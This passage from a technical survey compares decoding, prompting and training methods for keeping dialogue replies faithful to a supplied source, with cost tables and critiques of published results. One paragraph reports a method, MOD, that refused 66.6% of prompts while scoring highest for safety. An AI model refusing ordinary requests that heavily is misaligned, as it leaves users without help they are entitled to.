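With $p = 0.9$, raising $\alpha$ from 0.25 to 0.5 adds only 0.01 to PMI-Faith and lowers ROUGE-L by 0.03. Above 0.5, PMI-Faith falls too, even though the decoder optimises the same kind of ratio. This is probably because PMI-Faith is computed with BLOOM, which doesn't share all the errors of BART, the model that generates the replies. Scoring with a second model can therefore reveal over-optimisation that BART's own score would hide. Good replies in different words could explain a small drop in ROUGE-L, but not a drop to 0.05.

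More recent evidence comes from general assistants. Karmakar and colleagues cite Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023), who found that a reward model's score and the true reward diverge as optimisation increases. When Karmakar and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B, choosing the best of seven replies by reward gave a judged quality of 0.674, below the unguided model's 0.696. ARGS, which uses a reward at every token, scored 0.607 for quality. MOD had the highest safety score, 0.991, but it refused 66.6% of the prompts and scored 0.348 for quality.

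These results are consistent with over-optimisation but don't prove it. Karmakar and colleagues ran the rival methods with their published default settings, which may not have suited this model, and used a single judge from the same family as the model being tested. They also tested only one number of candidates, so their results can't show where quality began to fall.

Karmakar and colleagues' own method, *Swiss-Knife*, limits the pressure by choosing randomly among candidates and discounting uncertain scores. In a test on 125 harmful requests, comparing candidates this way produced four highly toxic replies, compared with nine when the higher score always won. These numbers are small, and the researchers acknowledge that some of the improvement may come from evasive replies. PMI-Decode uses a simpler protection, a limit on candidate tokens. At $p = 0.6$, ROUGE-L is still 0.38 even with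 the full weight on contrast.

Neither protection sets the right amount of search by itself. To find it, an operator has to try several amounts, rate the replies using people or a measure that the decoder doesn't optimise, and choose the amount with the highest ratings. The best amount can change whenever the model, the scorer or the sources change, so a setting that worked on FaithDial needs checking again before the system uses it to answer museum visitors.

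## Cost, access to the model, and the alternatives of prompting and training

A more extensive search takes more computation, whether or not it improves the reply. A language model computes the probabilities for the next token in one pass, a full run of its network, so ordinary decoding takes 100 passes to write a 100-token reply. Other decoding methods add passes of the language model, a scorer, or both.

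Choi and colleagues give per-token counts for classifier-guided methods, and the table applies them to a 100-token reply. The illustrative assumptions are that FUDGE scores $k = 50$ candidates for each token and that tree search runs $N = 50$ rounds.

| Method | Language-model passes | Scorer passes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | 100 | 0 |
| Comparison with and without the source | 200 | 0 |
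| NADO | 100 | 100 |
| FUDGE, k = 50 | 100 | 5,000 |
| KCTS, N = 50 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Best of 20 finished replies | 2,000 | 20 |

With the 200 candidates that Yang and Klein used, FUDGE would need 20,000 classifier passes.

These totals don't show how long a user waits. FUDGE can score all its candidates for a token at once, because none depends on another. Tree search has to run its rounds largely in sequence, because earlier scores determine where to search next. The wait also depends on the size of the scorer. Choi and colleagues made their classifiers by adding small adapters to the language model, which increased its parameters by only 0.21%. This saves memory, but running a classifier still requires running the large network.

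Guiding only the start of the reply takes less computation. With $N = 50$, guiding the first 16 of 100 tokens takes 1,684 passes, compared with 10,000 for guiding all 100. In the KCTS experiments, guiding the first 16 tokens kept most of the gain in groundedness, although full guidance in those experiments covered only the first 32 tokens.

Comparing the model's output with and without the source takes two passes. Nandwani and colleagues point out that these can run in parallel, but that the system may then handle only half as many replies. In MultiDoc2Dial, the document averages 166 words and the conversation 93, so the input without the document is 36% as long as the input with it.

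### SFAD: correcting the large model with a small one

*SFAD* (Chen, Wang and Hu, 2026) uses speculative decoding, which normally only makes generation faster, to try to make replies more faithful. In speculative decoding, a small draft model writes several tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass. If the draft model gave a token the probability $P_m$ and the large model gives it $P_M$, the system accepts the token with probability $\min(1, P_M/P_m)$. At the first rejection, it discards the rest of the draft and draws a replacement for the rejected token from a corrected distribution, so that the final text has the same probabilities as text from the large model alone.

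SFAD does not preserve this equivalence, by design. The researchers trained its draft model, Qwen3-1.7B, on about 36,000 examples to follow the supplied passage. They made half of these examples by pairing faithful answers with versions in which they had changed a name, distorted a number or reversed a relation. They left the large model, Qwen3-14B, unchanged.

At each token, SFAD measures how strongly a confident draft model disagrees with the large one:

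$$F = D_{\text{JS}}(P_M, P_m)\left(1 - \frac{H(P_m)}{\log |V|}\right)^2$$

Here $D_{\text{JS}}$ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, $H$ is entropy and $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary. If $F$ is below 0.5, ordinary speculative decoding continues. Otherwise, SFAD corrects the large model's raw score for each token that the draft model finds plausible:

$$z^*(v) = z_M(v) + \lambda \max(0,\; z_m(v) - z_M(v))$$

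The strength $\lambda$ lies between 0.5 and 1 and grows with $F$. The rule can raise a token's score but never lower it.

Suppose the museum's assistant has to complete "Visitors under". The large model gives "12" a score of 6 and "18" a score of 4, while the draft model gives them 2 and 7. With only these two candidates, $F$ is about 0.69, so SFAD intervenes. If $\lambda$ is 0.9, the score of "18" rises to 4 + 0.9 × 3 = 6.7. The odds were 7 to 1 in favor of "12", and are now 2 to 1 in favor of "18".

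The formula has a weakness because a model's raw scores have no fixed zero. Subtracting 4 from both of the draft model's scores would leave its probabilities and $F$ unchanged. But its score for "18" would fall to 3, below the large model's 4, so SFAD would make no correction.

Chen and colleagues measured speed and faithfulness on 200 cases in which the passage conflicted with what the model had learned. An automatic checker scored faithfulness from 0 to 100.

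| Threshold for F | Tokens corrected | Faithfulness | Speed relative to greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 48.2% | 86.7 | 2.12× |
| 0.5 (default) | 22.4% | 85.2 | 2.48× |
| 0.7 | 12.1% | 62.4 | 2.65× |
| 0.9 | 4.5% | 41.8 | 2.82× |
| Ordinary speculative decoding | 0% | 38.5 | 2.18× |

The best contrastive method scored about 63.5 and was slower than greedy decoding. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 makes generation 7% faster but lowers faithfulness by 23 points, and the researchers warn that a new subject area may need a different value.

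They attribute the low score of 38.5 to a draft model that ignores the passage. But exact speculative decoding reproduces the large model's behaviour, so the score more likely reflects Qwen3-14B itself. The test is also easier than one in a new domain would be, because its 200 cases come from a collection that supplied much of the draft model's training data.

The speed gain was smaller on question answering and summarisation, where SFAD took 0.78 to 0.85 times as long as plain Qwen3-14B, making it 1.2 to 1.3 times as fast. The larger gain was measured in time per token, so differences in answer length could explain part of the gap. CAD took twice as long as the plain model in the same tests. One of the summarisation sets uses dialogues as input, but no test scored conversational replies.

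### What each method needs from the model

An operator who runs an open-weight model can use any of these methods. If the model is available only through a commercial API, the choice depends on what the API returns.

| What the operator needs | Methods |
|---|---|
| Finished replies | Best-of-N selection, LARA's calibrated score, resampling |
| New endings for a partial reply | Selective Regenerative Decoding |
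| Probabilities of the likeliest next tokens | FUDGE, ECO, KCTS |
| Full probabilities from two runs or several models | CAD, AdaCAD, MOD, SFAD |
| Control over which tokens the model may choose | Grammar masks |
| Internal features or attention | DoGe, CoDe, InferenceGuard's critic |

A provider can apply a grammar on its own servers without revealing any probabilities. If the interface doesn't let the operator change probabilities during generation, a token-level method needs a separate request for each token, so a 100-token reply takes at least 100 requests. Interfaces differ between providers and models, so an operator should check what is available before committing to a method.

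A short list of probabilities is sometimes enough for contrast. In the age-limit example, "18" has a probability of 0.30 with the notice and 0.05 without it. Suppose the interface lists only the five most likely tokens, and "18" is not among them without the notice. If the fifth token has a probability of 0.06, "18" can't have more than that. PMI-Decode at $\alpha = 0.25$ would prefer "18" to "12" even if the probability of "18" without the notice were exactly 0.06, so the missing value doesn't change the preference here. AdaCAD, however, needs the full distributions to compute its divergence exactly.

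### Instructions in the prompt

Telling the model to use only the source requires no special access and adds little cost, since it lengthens the prompt by only a few words. How well it works depends on the model. In the KCTS experiments, prompted ChatGPT scored far higher for groundedness than unguided Flan-T5-XL. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 also did well, at 92.4, but Flan-T5-XXL scored only 75.5, no better than the smaller XL model. All these models date from 2023 or earlier.

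ChatGPT also did better than Flan-T5-XL with KCTS, although Choi and colleagues caution that the comparison may be unfair, since OpenAI has not disclosed how it built and trained ChatGPT. The result still matters to an operator choosing a system, because switching to a better model may achieve more than improving how a weaker one decodes.

Current models follow single instructions well, but combinations remain hard, as the multi-rule requests in the section on written policies showed.

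### Training on corrected replies

Models learn to embellish from the human conversations they are trained on. Changing the training can address this cause, while decoding leaves it in place. For FaithDial, ten trained workers rewrote 21,447 replies from Wizard of Wikipedia. Dziri and colleagues then compared T5 models trained on the original conversations with T5 models trained on the corrected ones. Human raters marked hallucinations and scored the faithful replies for cooperation with the user, originality of wording and how well they engaged the user.

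| Training of T5 | Hallucinated | Cooperative | Original wording | Engaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wizard of Wikipedia | 55.8% | 2.97 | 1.95 | 1.72 |
| The same, with control tokens | 44.2% | 1.97 | 0.92 | 1.33 |
| The same, dropping examples with high loss | 42.5% | 2.87 | 1.87 | 1.83 |
| FaithDial | 23.2% | 3.63 | 2.43 | 2.33 |
| FaithDial, with control tokens | 20.8% | 2.55 | 1.42 | 2.10 |
| FaithDial, with contrastive training | 19.9% | 3.79 | 2.92 | 2.60 |

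Correcting the data reduced hallucination more than either technique for coping with flawed data, and it improved the other qualities too. Control tokens still lowered hallucination slightly after training on FaithDial, but the replies became less cooperative and copied more. (The paper gives the rating scale as 1 to 4, so the 0.92 must be an error or the scale must start lower.)

Contrastive training, in the last row, teaches the model to match each context with its faithful reply instead of up to eight unfaithful ones. Some of the unfaithful replies came from a model given altered versions of the source, and others were hallucinations that workers had found in the original conversations. This version of T5 also responded appropriately to 83.2% of questions that the source couldn't answer, compared with 33.3% for a model trained on Wizard of Wikipedia.

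The benefit carried over to other conversations. On TopicalChat, T5 trained on FaithDial hallucinated in 41.0% of replies, compared with 71.4% for T5 trained on TopicalChat itself. But its replies were rated less cooperative, at 3.07 against 3.53. Replies in a new domain still need to be checked, even after training on corrected data.

### Control tokens with resampling

Rashkin and colleagues tested training and decoding separately and together. Control tokens require training, because the model has to learn what they mean. Resampling needs only finished replies and a checker, and it generates at most ten drafts. Human raters scored 100 replies from each version of T5 on a scale of 1 to 5.

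| Version of T5 | Faithfulness | Relevance | Passed the automatic entailment check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither method | 3.66 | 4.84 | 45.1% |
| Resampling | 4.14 | 4.77 | 74.7% |
| Control tokens | 4.64 | 4.66 | 89.0% |
| Both | 4.42 | 4.82 | 94.0% |

Adding resampling to control tokens raised the share of replies that passed the check but lowered the human score for faithfulness. The higher pass rate is weak evidence of greater faithfulness, since resampling uses the same check to select replies. Resampling also restored nearly all the relevance lost with control tokens alone.

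Resampling alone helped less. Rashkin and colleagues suggest this is because an untrained model may produce no acceptable reply in ten attempts. Resampling is still an option for systems that can't be retrained.

### MORE: training for several criteria at once

Operators can also build the balance between criteria into the model itself. Li, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *One Model, Multiple Goals*, do this for ByteDance's sales calls and customer service with a method called MORE. The source is a customer's record, which includes items such as a credit limit, an interest rate and a coupon. Each round of training has four steps:

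1. The model practises filling in missing details from a record and doing calculations, such as the interest on a loan. It earns a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. A copy of the improved model becomes the reference.
2. The model writes several replies to a customer.
3. DeepSeek-R1, another language model, scores the replies for qualities that include naturalness, consistency with the record, fidelity and coverage of the customer's needs. A further score measures word overlap with a human reply.
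4. The algorithm combines the scores and trains the model towards the better replies, with a penalty for moving away from the reference.

Step 4 uses a weighted sum whose weights change during training. For each reward, the algorithm estimates the size of the gradient, which measures how strongly that reward would currently change the model. It ranks the $n$ rewards from the largest gradient to the smallest and gives the reward at rank $r$ the weight $1 - (r-1)/n$. With five rewards, the weights are 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. This stabilises training, but the weights don't reflect the operator's priorities. Fidelity gets the smallest weight whenever its gradient is the smallest, however harmful a false statement would be.

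On the sales data, MORE raised Qwen3-8B's fidelity score from 1.13 after ordinary fine-tuning to 1.28, and its naturalness score from 0.77 to 1.65. Mixing the reasoning and conversation rewards during training, instead of using them in separate stages, gave a fidelity score of only 1.14. The evaluation used the same kinds of DeepSeek-R1 scores as the training, which favours MORE. But professional annotators who rated 241 replies per model also rated MORE above the three rival training methods they assessed.

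The paper's sample conversation suggests that unfaithful replies can remain. The prompt tells the model to follow the customer's record strictly and never to exceed the credit limit. In the record, a Ms Guo has a limit of 1,000 yuan and a coupon that expired the day before the call. Yet a sample reply to a Ms Guo, apparently the same customer, offers up to 30,000 yuan interest-free.

ByteDance tested MORE on live traffic for 14 days. In sales, conversions rose by 16.53% overall and by 30.09% among the people it reached. In customer service, user satisfaction rose by 1.12% and transfers to human agents fell by 1.83%. However, MORE replaced a scripted system in sales and a search over stored answers in customer service. The trial therefore doesn't show that MORE is better than another language model, and conversions don't measure faithfulness.

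In a separate trial against human agents, MORE's conversion rate was about 89% of theirs, and its gain over no contact was about 60% of theirs. These figures imply that people who were not called converted at roughly 73% of the human agents' rate, so contact by MORE raised conversion by about 23% and contact by a person raised it by about 38%.

Training took about 47 hours on eight GPUs, or 376 GPU-hours. A decoding method that added one GPU-second to every reply would use that much computation after 1.35 million replies. The sales campaign reached 3.1 million people, so training can use less computation at this scale. Training is harder to justify for a museum that answers a few hundred questions a day and changes its rules every season.

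Li and colleagues also compare training with prompting on MultiWOZ. MORE, using an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, provided all the requested information in 84.8% of conversations. ProTOD, which guides a language model through prompts, did so in 83.3%. MORE's combined score was 11 points higher, but nearly 10 of those points came from overlap with the reference replies. The ProTOD result came from an earlier paper, so differences between the underlying models may also have affected the comparison.

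### What decoding adds after training

Decoding can still help a model trained on corrected data, as PMI-Decode did for BART-Large after fine-tuning on FaithDial. On MultiDoc2Dial with beam sampling, PMI-Decode raised the Q2 faithfulness score from 0.62 to 0.66 without reducing overlap with the reference replies (BLEU went from 30.50 to 30.69). However, BART-Large is an old model and had not received the kind of training that MORE uses.

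Choi and colleagues found a similar benefit in summarisation. KCTS raised Flan-T5's human score for groundedness from 2.60 to 2.97 out of 3, slightly above ChatGPT's 2.93, even though Flan-T5's training had already included the news collection used for the test. Completeness rose from 2.13 to 2.40 but stayed well below ChatGPT's 2.88. The raters saw only 50 summaries from each system and agreed only moderately on groundedness.

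In dialogue, Choi and colleagues compared KCTS with fine-tuning but did not combine them. Fine-tuning scored better on the automatic measure of groundedness, but people didn't rate the fine-tuned model's replies. The lack of human ratings is a reason for caution, because T5 often hallucinated in the FaithDial tests after training on Wizard of Wikipedia.

Other results suggest that decoding methods help less as the model improves. CopyGen added little on realistic tasks after fine-tuning, and CAD did not improve Qwen2.5-14B. A grammar can still be worthwhile for a well-trained model, because it can exclude a forbidden statement that training only makes less likely. No published study appears to compare prompting, training and decoding on the same recent model in source-based dialogue, with human ratings and equal computing budgets.
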